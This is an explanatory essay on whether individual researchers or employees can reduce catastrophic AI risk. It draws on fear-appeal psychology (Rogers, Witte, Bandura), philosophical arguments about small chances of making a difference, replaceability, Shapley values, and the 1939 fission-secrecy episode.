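# Self-efficacy and response efficacy in AI risk: can one researcher or company change the outcome?

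## What do self-efficacy and response efficacy mean, and do they lead people to act?

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a given action. Response efficacy is the belief that the action would reduce a threat. Psychologists developed both ideas in the 1970s and 1980s, largely to understand why people who know about a danger to their health often do nothing about it. For example, a smoker may accept that cigarettes cause cancer but doubt that he can stop.

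The same two beliefs matter in the debate over advanced artificial intelligence, because some of the people who build AI systems think these systems could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Worried employees and outside critics have proposed a pause, which is a temporary stop to some or all training or release of advanced models.

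Suppose an engineer at one of these companies thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe in her lifetime, and some colleagues ask her to sign an open letter calling on management to pause training. She has to judge how bad the catastrophe would be and how likely it is. She also has to judge whether she is able to sign. Typing her name takes a minute, but she may fear for her job, or her contract may restrict what she can say in public. Finally, she has to judge whether signing would make the catastrophe any less likely. Her answers may not all favor signing. She may be frightened and free to speak but think the letter is useless, while a colleague thinks public pressure would work but does not dare to sign.

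### Two theories of fear and action

The psychologist Ronald Rogers published protection motivation theory in 1975. He wanted to explain the effect of fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger in order to move people towards a recommended action. According to Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory*, a review of the theory and its later uses, Rogers divided such a message into the harmfulness of the event, the probability that it will happen, and how well the recommended response works. Each part prompts a matching judgement in the reader's mind, and the judgements together produce a motivation to protect oneself. Rogers at first assumed that they multiply:

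motivation = severity × probability × response efficacy

Multiplying the factors means that a zero for any one of them makes the product zero. Suppose the engineer rates the severity of an AI catastrophe at 10 out of 10 and its probability at 5 out of 10, but thinks the letter has no chance of helping. Her motivation to sign is then 10 × 5 × 0 = 0, and a more alarming account of AI would not raise it.

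In 1983 Rogers revised the theory, adding self-efficacy, the drawbacks of acting and the rewards of not acting. He grouped all the factors into two appraisals. In the threat appraisal, people weigh how severe the danger is and how exposed they are to it against what they gain by carrying on as before. In the coping appraisal, they weigh whether the response works and whether they can manage it against the drawbacks of acting. For a smoker, the main drawback of quitting is nicotine withdrawal. For the engineer, the drawback of speaking up might be a quarrel with her manager, and the rewards of staying quiet include her salary and interesting work.

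*Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983) tested the enlarged theory on 153 undergraduate smokers. The students read invented essays that varied in how probable and how serious they made the consequences of smoking, how much quitting would help, and how able smokers are to control the habit. Self-efficacy was the strongest predictor of intentions, according to Newcastle University. *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals* (Rogers, 1985) gave 89 undergraduates information about a hypothetical danger and found that the effects of the components add rather than multiply. This changes the prediction for the engineer, because under an additive rule, severity and probability push her towards signing even if she expects nothing from the letter. Many people could therefore sign because they are alarmed, with little confidence that signing helps.

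Neither version of the rule explains why some frightening messages backfire. Kim Witte, a communication scholar, introduced the extended parallel process model to address this problem in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). She built it on Howard Leventhal's older distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it.

In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) says that people first appraise the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant to them, they stop there and do not respond. If it seems serious, they become afraid, and the fear motivates them to appraise efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response works and whether they can do it. If the message lacks this information, they rely on past experience and prior beliefs. Perceived threat therefore determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines what form the reaction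 takes.

When people see a serious threat and believe they can avert it, Witte expects danger control: they think about the danger and change their attitudes, intentions and behaviour to reduce it. In her example, a person at risk of skin cancer resolves to wear sunscreen on the next trip to the beach. If people see no workable way to avert the threat, she expects fear control, in which they try to reduce their fear instead. They avoid the subject, play down the threat, or decide that whoever sent the message is manipulating them. For example, a person who thinks it is too late to prevent skin cancer tries not to think about it.

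Witte says people switch from one process to the other at a "critical point", when perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. People with high efficacy never reach it, so more threat brings more action, while those with low efficacy reach it at once. For people in between, willingness to act rises with the threat for a while, then collapses when the danger starts to look insurmountable. If Witte is right, steadily worsening news about AI could first push a moderately hopeful engineer towards signing and later lead her to avoid the subject altogether.

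Witte also applied the model to public reactions to technology. Radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer, is cheap to test for and fairly easy to deal with, but Americans largely ignored official warnings in 1988 because they did not feel threatened. By contrast, people dread nuclear accidents and feel they have little control over them. After the Chernobyl disaster, European authorities reassured people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear plants, only 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Witte's list of hazards did not include AI, but her description of the nuclear case fits it fairly well.

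### Ability, futility and the group

Witte treats low efficacy as one condition, whether people doubt themselves or the response. The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura, who developed the concept of self-efficacy from work on treating phobias, thought the difference mattered a great deal. In *Self-efficacy*, Bandura (1977) separated the conviction that one can perform an action from the estimate that the action will lead to a certain outcome. He called that estimate an "outcome expectancy". It is broader than response efficacy because it covers every result a person foresees. For the engineer, it includes the letter's effect on both AI risk and her next promotion.

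Bandura named four sources of self-efficacy: one's own past successes, watching others succeed, verbal persuasion, and bodily states such as a racing heart. Past success has the most influence. The engineer can build a record of success at speaking up, for instance by raising a concern at work and finding that nothing terrible happens. She can hardly build one at preventing a catastrophe, because if none occurs, she will not know whether she helped prevent it.

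Bandura (1982) argued in *Self efficacy mechanism in human agency* that people give up for two different reasons. Some doubt that they can do what is needed. Others are sure of their abilities but expect no result, because their surroundings are unresponsive or hostile. Training and encouragement can help people who doubt themselves, but they do little for people facing an unresponsive institution, who need the institution itself to change. Bandura described four typical reactions, depending on whether people believe they can act and whether they expect acting to bring results.

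| | Effort brings results | Effort brings no results |
|---|---|---|
| **People believe they are able** | Assured action | Protest, grievance, activism, attempts to change the surroundings |
| **People doubt their ability** | Self-criticism and despondency, as they watch others succeed | Resignation and apathy |

The top right cell is the most relevant to AI companies. Their technical staff are capable people with other job offers, and those who think management will not listen have high self-efficacy but expect little result. Witte would predict that they deny or avoid the threat, at least if they see it as grave. Bandura predicts that they will feel resentment, work together to change the company's practice, and leave if change proves too hard and they have somewhere else to go.

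Witte and Bandura even classify protest differently. Witte lists angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as a way of coping with fear, while Bandura sees protest as an attempt to gain control over the system that decides the outcomes. They disagree partly because Witte starts from a message with a recommended action and counts protest as a rejection of it. In the engineer's case, protest is the recommended action, so Bandura's account seems the better guide to her behaviour.

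A letter is also a group effort, so it involves what Bandura called collective efficacy, a group's belief that its members can reach a goal by acting together. He argued that this belief influences what a group attempts, how hard its members work and how long they persist after failures. He also argued that it grows out of individual self-efficacy, because people who firmly doubt themselves do not easily form a confident group. In the studies of political activism he reviewed, protesters were generally better educated than non-protesters, believed more strongly in their ability to influence events, and had already had some success. Bandura therefore disputed the common view that hopelessness breeds militancy, though he admitted that much of this research used crude, global measures of efficacy. He also listed conditions that weaken collective efficacy, including technologies that most people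 neither understand nor expect to influence, organisations that obscure who is responsible, and factions with separate interests.

### What the experiments found

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) ran the largest test of the two kinds of efficacy information in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. They screened 821 manuscripts and kept 84 that reported suitable experiments. The experiments had 19,736 participants and provided 158 comparisons between people who received a fear appeal and people who received a weaker one, a neutral message or nothing. The outcome was what people intended to do or did.

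Fear appeals worked on average, with an effect of d = 0.31. The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, so the average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 62 percent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.35 when the message included a statement that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when it included no information about this. Statements that people are able to perform the action made no such difference, with an effect of 0.29 when they were included and 0.31 when they were not. Bigsby and Albarracín also did not find that messages needed both kinds of information, although the theories of Rogers and Witte suggest that they would.

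Self-efficacy may still be important, because the comparison measures what a message contained, and a smoker who reads that quitting is easy may not believe it. Only one of the 84 manuscripts described an experiment that varied self-efficacy information separately from response efficacy information. In a smaller set of 19 comparisons, where the experimenters varied the efficacy content of a frightening message, response efficacy information alone had an effect of 0.73 and both kinds together had an effect of 0.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence suggests only that telling people they can take an action adds little once they have read that the action works.

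That result is somewhat plausible for the engineer, who can sign easily. But about 80 percent of the comparisons concerned health. In the eleven on environmental or social problems, which are more like AI risk, the average effect of a fear appeal was 0.06, which is close to zero.

Witte's prediction of denial has less support than her prediction of action. Bigsby and Albarracín found no significant backfire from messages that disparaged the recommended action or people's ability to perform it, although few experimenters had tried such messages. Roberto, Zhou and Lu measured avoidance directly in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy on College Students' Social Distancing*, surveying 164 American students in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and again a month later. Students who were more afraid, and those who thought distancing was effective and feasible, intended to do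 more of it, and intentions strongly predicted the distancing they reported a month later. The more frightened students were also slightly less likely to avoid the subject, the opposite of Witte's prediction.

One survey of students during a pandemic cannot settle this, and Roberto and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 was too prominent to ignore. But an earlier review they summarise was also inconclusive. Of seven studies that tested whether fear causes defensive reactions, two supported the idea, two contradicted it and three gave mixed results. Students with higher efficacy did avoid the subject less in 2020, so a link between feeling powerless and avoiding the subject remains plausible. The evidence is not strong enough, though, to conclude that an AI researcher who stops talking about the risk must be in denial.

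Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking or infection, because one person's contribution is tiny and the result depends on what millions of others do. *Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory for predicting climate change mitigation* (Frantz, Bushkin and O'Keefe, 2024) combined data from seven online experiments involving 3,761 American adults. Participants rated how much climate change would affect them, how easy it would be for them to address it, and how effective their own actions would be. They then said how likely they were, in the next six months, to take actions such as flying less or writing to an elected official.

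Political leaning, belief in climate change, ethnicity and gender accounted for 24.7 percent of the variation in intentions. Adding threat and efficacy raised this to 45.6 percent. People who thought their own actions were effective and feasible intended to do more, although none of them could noticeably affect the climate alone.

Frantz and colleagues expected collective efficacy to matter more than it did. They cite Bandura's view that people will unite behind a cause when they see that the action works, that individuals can do it, and that most others are willing to join. When they added ratings of what people in general could do, and of the threat to people in general, the share of variation explained rose only from 46.2 to 46.8 percent. They suggest American individualism may be the reason, and cite a study of water shortages in Iran in which collective efficacy predicted farmers' responses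 better than personal efficacy did.

In the experimental part of the work, some participants read about how quickly the air had cleared over two Indian cities during the COVID-19 lockdown, others imagined good or bad futures, and others read about scientists' accurate predictions. Messages meant to raise efficacy raised it slightly, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Across the seven experiments combined, none of the messages reliably changed what people intended to do, and none of the experiments measured what people did afterwards.

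This does not show whether the belief causes the action. People may fly less because they think it helps, or they may have already decided to fly less and then rate it as effective. Frantz and colleagues also averaged ratings of ease and effectiveness into a single score, so their results cannot show which of the two mattered.

A sense of duty may also be part of why people act. Newcastle University describes a study of climate action in which the researcher predicted intentions better after adding moral obligation to the theory. The engineer might sign the letter because she thinks a decent person in her position ought to, whatever she expects it to achieve.

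### From a signature to a lower risk

Most of this research concerns actions already known to work. When a psychologist studies why people skip a tetanus vaccination, medicine has already established that the vaccine works, so low response efficacy is a mistaken belief and the practical task is to correct it. But nobody has established that an open letter, a resignation or a pause makes an AI catastrophe less likely. An engineer who doubts that a letter would help may be right, and she isn't in denial if she puts her effort elsewhere.

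Control over the outcome differs too. A smoker who quits lowers his own risk of cancer whatever his neighbours do. The engineer's signature can reduce the risk only by influencing what her managers, rival companies and perhaps a government decide. She also bears the personal consequences of signing, while any benefit goes to everyone, including colleagues who kept quiet. The action might also do harm, because a careful company that pauses might let a careless one take the lead, whereas quitting cigarettes very rarely makes lung cancer more likely.

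Perceived efficacy, which psychologists measure, needs to be separated from actual efficacy, which is how much an action changes the chance of the outcome, whatever the actor believes. Actual efficacy depends on the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the action and what would have happened without it. If management was going to pause anyway, a letter followed by a pause may have achieved nothing. Someone may give up a career for no gain in safety if they overrate actual efficacy, or pass up a real chance to help if they underrate it.

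A route from the engineer's signature to a lower risk has four stages:

action → immediate response → change in developers' or governments' conduct → change in risk

She signs the letter, newspapers cover it, more colleagues add their names, and management calls a meeting. The company then delays a training run, or legislators take up a bill. Finally, the delay or the resulting law makes a catastrophe less likely, for example because safety researchers use the extra months to find a dangerous flaw. Any of these steps can fail. Management may hold the meeting and continue training as planned, or the company may pause while a competitor trains an equally dangerous model. If each step has only a modest chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is small, but even a small chance of helping to avert a catastrophe could be worth a signature.

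Evidence gets scarcer at each stage. Anyone can count signatures and news stories. Changes in conduct are often visible, but attributing them to the letter requires some knowledge of what a company or government had planned before it. The change in risk is the hardest to establish because no AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there are no past frequencies to calculate it from. Estimates of it rest on arguments about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what would prevent one, so people who agree on every fact about the letter can still disagree about whether it made anyone safer.

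## How can the effect of one person among many be calculated?

The engineer's signature will most likely not affect whether the letter succeeds. If 800 colleagues have already signed, management is unlikely to ignore 800 names but give way to 801. Resigning looks just as futile, since a company with thousands of staff does not stop training models because one employee leaves. The philosopher Julia Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, calls this the "inefficacy challenge". Her main examples are driving and flying, but she notes that it applies to activism too. Many signatures on a petition may change a government's decision, even though any one ordinary signature seems to make no difference.

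The usual reply is that a signature has a small chance of making a very large difference. Whether that is a good reason to sign depends on how small the chance is and how large the difference would be.

### The expected effect of a signature

Suppose the letter has a threshold, a number of signatures at which management and other developers start to take it seriously. The engineer is pivotal if the letter reaches that number with her signature and falls short without it. Her expected effect on the risk is then:

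expected effect = chance of being pivotal × rise in the chance of the policy if the letter reaches the threshold × cut in risk if the policy comes about

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real letter, so the following numbers are only an illustration. The engineer has a 1 in 2,000 chance of tipping the letter into effectiveness. An effective letter raises the chance that developers set up a mechanism for slowing down by 10 percentage points. The mechanism cuts the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point. Multiplying gives

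1/2,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0000005

or 5 in 10 million. With 8 billion people alive, that is 4,000 expected lives. "Expected" means an average over everything that might happen, and in 1,999 cases out of 2,000 her signature has no effect at all.

| Change to the example | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 |
| Her chance of being pivotal is 1 in 2 million | 4 |
| An effective letter raises the chance of a mechanism by 1 point | 400 |
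| The mechanism cuts the risk by 0.01 points | 40 |
| All three inputs are ten times smaller | 4 |
| She knows the threshold is out of reach | 0 |
| The mechanism raises the risk by 1 point | −4,000 |

If management would respond only to 1,000 names and the company has 600 employees, an internal letter would fail even if all of them signed it, however valuable a slowdown might be. The letter could also backfire, for instance if only careful developers join the mechanism and careless ones overtake them. If the engineer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the mechanism cuts the risk by 1 point and a 40 percent chance that it raises it by 1 point, the expected cut is 0.2 points and her signature saves an expected 800 lives. If the possible increase is 2 points instead, her signature leads to an expected 800 additional deaths.

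The calculation also has to include side effects. Suppose signing reduces her influence over safety decisions at work, and this raises the risk of extinction by one in a million. That is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, twice what the signature gains. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 20,000 by thinking about it, so the calculation is more useful for finding out which assumptions the case for signing depends on than for estimating how many lives it would save.

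### Why small chances count

The classic defence of counting such chances comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. Derek Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" attacks the idea that in very large groups nobody's contribution matters, and one of the mistakes is to treat very small chances as zero. He considers a voter in a large, closely fought American state, whose chance of deciding a presidential election was about 1 in 100 million on the estimates he cites. There were about 200 million Americans at the time. If the better candidate's victory would bring each of them an average benefit of b, and voting costs c, the expected gain from one vote is

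(200 million × b) ÷ 100 million − c = 2b − c

For someone who cares about everyone equally, voting is therefore worthwhile whenever b is more than half of c. Parfit also imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If each of the many components in a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a country with many reactors would fairly soon have a catastrophe.

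Another of the five mistakes is to credit each person with an equal share of what the group achieves. In Parfit's example, a hundred miners are trapped in rising floodwater, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four rescuers are on their way, and a fifth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five go to the mine, each one's share is twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so the fifth rescuer would save no one extra by joining them, and the ten people would die. The engineer should likewise ask what would change if she did not sign, rather than divide the letter's success by the number of signatures.

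Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) applies the argument from small chances to collective action in general. Its main example is a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. A butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells, so most purchases do not affect the order. But a shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group of buyers whose total is an exact multiple of 25. In that case, one fewer purchase would have spared 25 chickens. The expected effect of a purchase is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. The size of the crate does not change this result, because a crate of 100 makes the chance four times smaller and the effect four times larger.

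If management needs 10,000 names on the letter instead of 1,000 before it slows down, any one name is probably about ten times less likely to be decisive, but the slowdown is not ten times as valuable. The two effects therefore don't cancel as they did in the previous case.

Perhaps the letter has no sharp threshold, and each name only makes management slightly more worried. Parfit has a similar case in which a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that serves a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, yet together the donors relieve a great deal of suffering. Kagan thinks such cases must contain thresholds. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches that each add an imperceptible amount of current. The victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in agony when all are on, so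 his answer must change somewhere in between. Nefsky rejects this argument, but the engineer's calculation doesn't depend on who is right. If each of 2,000 signatures raises the chance of a slowdown mechanism by 0.005 points, together they raise it by 10 points, and her expected effect is again 4,000 lives.

### When the threshold is far away

Kagan allows one exception. If a reliable informant tells the shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day, she knows hers will be the 67th. Since 67 is not a multiple of 25, her expected effect on chickens is zero. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) argues that people are often in nearly that position, because they know a lot about how the system around them works.

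Mark Budolfson gives the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to add one T-shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the extra 5,000. The real chance that sales reach exactly 18,001 is far lower, so the expected effect of buying a T-shirt is close to zero. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have buffers like Richard's surplus. Shops throw away or resell some meat, and ranchers may respond to bad market conditions by feeding their cattle less. Even if these buffers are small, as long as they are reliable, one purchase is very unlikely to make any difference at the far end of the chain.

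The engineer's chance of being pivotal depends just as heavily on what she knows. Suppose management will respond to 1,000 signatures, so she is pivotal only if exactly 999 other people sign. If she thinks every number of other signatures from 0 to 1,999 is equally likely, her chance is the original 1 in 2,000. If experience with similar letters leads her to expect about 700 other signatures, on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, her chance is about 1 in 7 billion, and the expected benefit falls from 4,000 lives to about a thousandth of one life. If she expects about 999 with the same spread, her chance is roughly 1 in 125 and the expected benefit is about 64,000 lives.

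However, she probably does not know the threshold. Richard has a fixed rule for printing T-shirts, but managers are unlikely to have decided how many signatures would change their minds. Suppose she still expects about 700 other signatures but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the threshold is between 501 and 1,000, with each number equally likely. Her chance of being pivotal is then about 1 in 10,000, and the expected benefit is 800 lives. Budolfson's objection is therefore strongest where people understand the mechanism well. It seems weaker for a letter to an AI company, unless the company has made clear that no number of signatures would change its mind.

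Whether one person makes a difference can also depend on timing. Nefsky reports another of Budolfson's arguments, that if one car trip pushes greenhouse gases over a threshold, somebody else's trip would have done the same an instant later. She replies that global emissions may one day peak, and if the peak fell exactly on a threshold, every earlier trip would have made a difference. A letter that stays open indefinitely resembles rising emissions, because without the engineer the thousandth name might arrive an hour later. If the letter has a deadline, or management decides on a fixed day, one missing name can change the result.

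Budolfson concludes that expected consequences cannot explain what people ought to do in such cases, while Kagan thinks they can. But their disagreement about the size of the expected effect depends largely on one input, the chance of being pivotal. Facts about turnout and how the company makes decisions would help the engineer estimate that chance more than further philosophy would.

### Helping without making a difference

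Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, questions an assumption behind the whole dispute by arguing that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference to it. She imagines people voting for Hillary Clinton against Donald Trump. Many would see their votes as small but real progress towards a Clinton victory, without supposing that a single vote could decide the result, and Nefsky thinks they would be right.

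Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out Nefsky's account as two conditions. For the engineer, signing could help if, at the time she signs, both of these are true:

- The letter might fail at least partly because too few people sign.
- The letter might succeed at least partly because enough people sign.

Andrea Asker contrasts this with passengers who bail out a leaking ship with buckets, when infallible pumps will start just before it is too late. Their work may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it is superfluous because the pumps would have saved the ship anyway. By the same test, signing does not help if the board has already decided to pause, or if management will refuse whatever happens.

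Nefsky's account would explain why a signature can have a point even when nobody expects it to be decisive, but it does not give the size of the benefit. A letter can satisfy both conditions whether it has 50 signatories or 50,000, so the conditions do not help the engineer choose between signing and spending the evening on safety research. Asker argues that the account fails by the standards Nefsky applies to her rivals, including that a reason to act should be strong enough to outweigh a minor inconvenience. Nefsky concludes that the resulting duty is "imperfect", meaning that people must do enough of this sort of thing over time but need not do it on every occasion. If so, the engineer could skip one letter without doing wrong, but could not skip them all.

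The engineer might also sign out of duty or solidarity, whatever the effect. Nefsky does not think such motives can fully explain why someone should contribute. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) points out that if pouring a pint into the water cart matters only because it expresses concern, holding up a banner would do just as well. If it matters as a way of doing one's part, that already assumes the pint is useful. The engineer still has to ask whether her signature could do any good. Helping in Nefsky's sense may give her a reason to sign, but it does not make her signature any more effective.

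### Would someone else do the work?

The effect of resigning is also hard to calculate because the company can hire someone else. Parfit gives a case in which a rescuer can save either J's life or K's arm. If she saves K's arm, someone else will certainly save J, but nobody else can save the arm. She should save the arm, although a life is worth more, because J will live either way.

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applied this reasoning to jobs. The philosopher William MacAskill imagines Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a doctor with a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity might hire someone slightly less efficient who would save nine. By taking it she therefore saves one extra life a week. In general:

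net effect = own contribution × (1 − share that others would replace)

For Sophie, this is 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.

Suppose a capabilities researcher, whose work makes AI models more powerful, adds 10 units of risk over two years. If others would replace 90 percent of that work after she left, her resignation removes 1 unit of risk, not 10. A safety researcher, who works on preventing models from causing harm, might remove 10 units over the same period. If others would replace 90 percent of his work, his staying makes the company only 1 unit safer. High replaceability therefore weakens the capabilities researcher's reason to leave and the safety researcher's reason to stay. A manager who tells the first that she is replaceable and the second that he is indispensable should explain the difference to both. It could be justified, for example, if the company fills capabilities posts at once but leaves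 safety posts empty. If others would replace only 30 percent of the safety work, the safety researcher's staying removes 7 units of risk.

MacAskill used replaceability to defend some "morally controversial" jobs. In his view, an engineer who turns down a job at a petrochemical company probably does little for the climate, because someone else will take it, but if she accepts, she could give much of a high salary to charity. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity that MacAskill co-founded, also used a simple form of the argument in its early days, partly to defend jobs that might do harm. It later retreated from this position and apologised in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). An employer may find no suitable substitute at the same salary, and the best candidate may be much better than the next. Even if others would otherwise do half of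 the work, someone who takes a very harmful job still adds a great deal of harm.

These considerations can change the answer a lot. Suppose the capabilities researcher's company has an 80 percent chance of filling her post, her successor would be 75 percent as productive, and the post would stand empty for three months of a two-year project. On average, the company would then replace 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.875, or about 53 percent, of her contribution, so her resignation would remove almost 5 units of risk. If the company has to pay her successor more, it also has less to spend on other research.

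Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised comparing a person only with their replacement, because the replacement may leave a job that someone else then fills. Suppose a researcher contributes the same amount to risk at any company. Company A replaces the 10-unit researcher with a 9-unit researcher from company B. Company B then hires an 8-unit researcher from company C, and C finds no replacement. The contribution to risk falls by 1 unit at A, 1 at B and 8 at C, a total equal to the first researcher's 10 units. If C instead recruits a newcomer to the field who contributes 6 units, the total loss is 4. A company may therefore fill a vacancy within a week while the field loses much of what the departing researcher contributed. The field's loss depends on how many capable people would enter AI research only because someone else had left it.

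Companies make the same argument when they say that someone else will build a system if they don't. The argument is most convincing when several rivals are close behind, have the money and the computer chips, and would build much the same thing. If the nearest rival is a year behind, it may eventually build everything the company would have built, but the extra year can still lower the risk if safety researchers or legislators use it. If the system would cost the rival much more to build than it would cost the company, the rival may build a smaller one or give up.

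A less skilled replacement may be slower but also less careful, so others can replace more than 100 percent of the harm. If a careful company's system would add 10 units of risk and its successor's would add 12, the replaced share is 120 percent and the careful company's net effect is 10 × (1 − 1.2) = −2. Its presence therefore lowers the risk by 2 units. This is a coherent argument for staying, but it depends on the company's rivals being more dangerous than it is, which the company is poorly placed to judge impartially. It also depends on how those rivals would react.

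Even if it is true that others would have caused the same harm anyway, that may not excuse anyone. Parfit describes two people, X and Y, who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. In 1984 Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Parfit (1988) withdrew this in the rough draft *What We Together Do*, deciding that morality never needs to appeal to what people do together, and that each person should do whatever has the greatest expected goodness, given the evidence about what others will do. An executive who follows this later view still has to estimate how likely rivals are to build the system, rather than assume they will, and how likely they are to hold back if her company proposes that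 they all do.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose three companies each build a system that causes the same catastrophe, and any one of the systems would have been enough. The counterfactual effect of each company is zero, yet together they caused all of the harm. Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that counterfactual effects are a poor measure of impact when several agents are involved, partly because these effects need not add up to what the group achieved.

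Crediting each signatory with the difference their own signature made can overcount or undercount the letter's effect. With the original numbers, an effective letter is worth 0.10 × 0.01 × 8 billion, or 8 million expected lives. If the threshold is 1,000 and exactly 1,000 people sign, the letter would have failed if any one of them had not signed. Each signatory can therefore claim all 8 million lives, and the claims add up to 8 billion, 1,000 times the letter's actual effect. If 1,001 people sign, the letter would have succeeded without any one of them, so the claims add up to zero.

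Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoid this problem. A participant's Shapley value is the amount their arrival adds when participants join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. If the letter works only if all 1,000 people sign, the last to sign is credited with all 8 million lives. Each person is last in one of every 1,000 possible orders, so each person's Shapley value is 8 million ÷ 1,000, or 8,000 lives.

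Credit need not be equal. Suppose a letter would do 60 units of good, but only if an organiser writes it and at least one of two famous scientists, Ann and Ben, supports it.

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival makes the letter effective |
|---|---|
| Organiser, Ann, Ben | Ann |
| Organiser, Ben, Ann | Ben |
| Ann, organiser, Ben | Organiser |
| Ann, Ben, organiser | Organiser |
| Ben, organiser, Ann | Organiser |
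| Ben, Ann, organiser | Organiser |

The organiser gets four sixths of the credit, or 40 units, and the scientists get 10 each. If both scientists sign, each has a counterfactual effect of zero, because the other's signature would have been enough.

*Shapley values*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says the method gives equal credit for equal contributions and can prevent people from counting the same impact twice. Nuño Sempere's essay, also titled *Shapley values*, describes them in its subtitle as better than counterfactuals. But using them to decide what to do can lead to the mistake Parfit described in 1984. The fifth rescuer at the mine would have a Shapley value of 20 lives if he joined the other four, and 10 if he went elsewhere. If he went by Shapley values, he would join them, which would save no one extra and leave ten people elsewhere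 to die.

Shapley values are more useful when people decide at the same time and each takes the others' choices for granted. Suppose two safety researchers could each do 60 units of good on their own projects, or 100 units together on a joint project that needs both. If each assumes the other will join, each counts the full 100 units as the effect of joining, so both join. Together they achieve 100 units, when working separately would have achieved 120. Each researcher's Shapley value on the joint project is only 50, so comparing Shapley values would have led both to work alone. They could also have avoided the mistake by discussing their plans and comparing the totals before deciding.

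## Have scientists stopped or slowed a technology by their own decision before?

Scientists have stopped dangerous work by agreement at least twice, both times briefly and over a narrow range of experiments. Biologists put off certain kinds of genetic engineering for seven months in 1974 and 1975, and in January 2012 influenza researchers began a year-long pause on experiments to make bird flu more contagious. But nuclear physicists could not agree in 1939 to keep their uranium results secret, though American physicists managed it a year later. Geneticists' warnings also did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui from creating gene-edited babies, whose existence became public in November 2018.

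### Fission secrecy, 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, those could break up further atoms, and the energy would grow enormously. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart (1976) used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did about it. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists disliked the idea of secret science and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time.

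After the discovery of uranium fission in December 1938, Szilard, by then in New York without a job, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem, to say that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris about his fission research but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

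The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia papers. Their friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. This was a conditional commitment, meaning a promise to act if named others do the same. Two prominent British physicists offered support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan although he doubted it would work.

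Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. He expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made his team's discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

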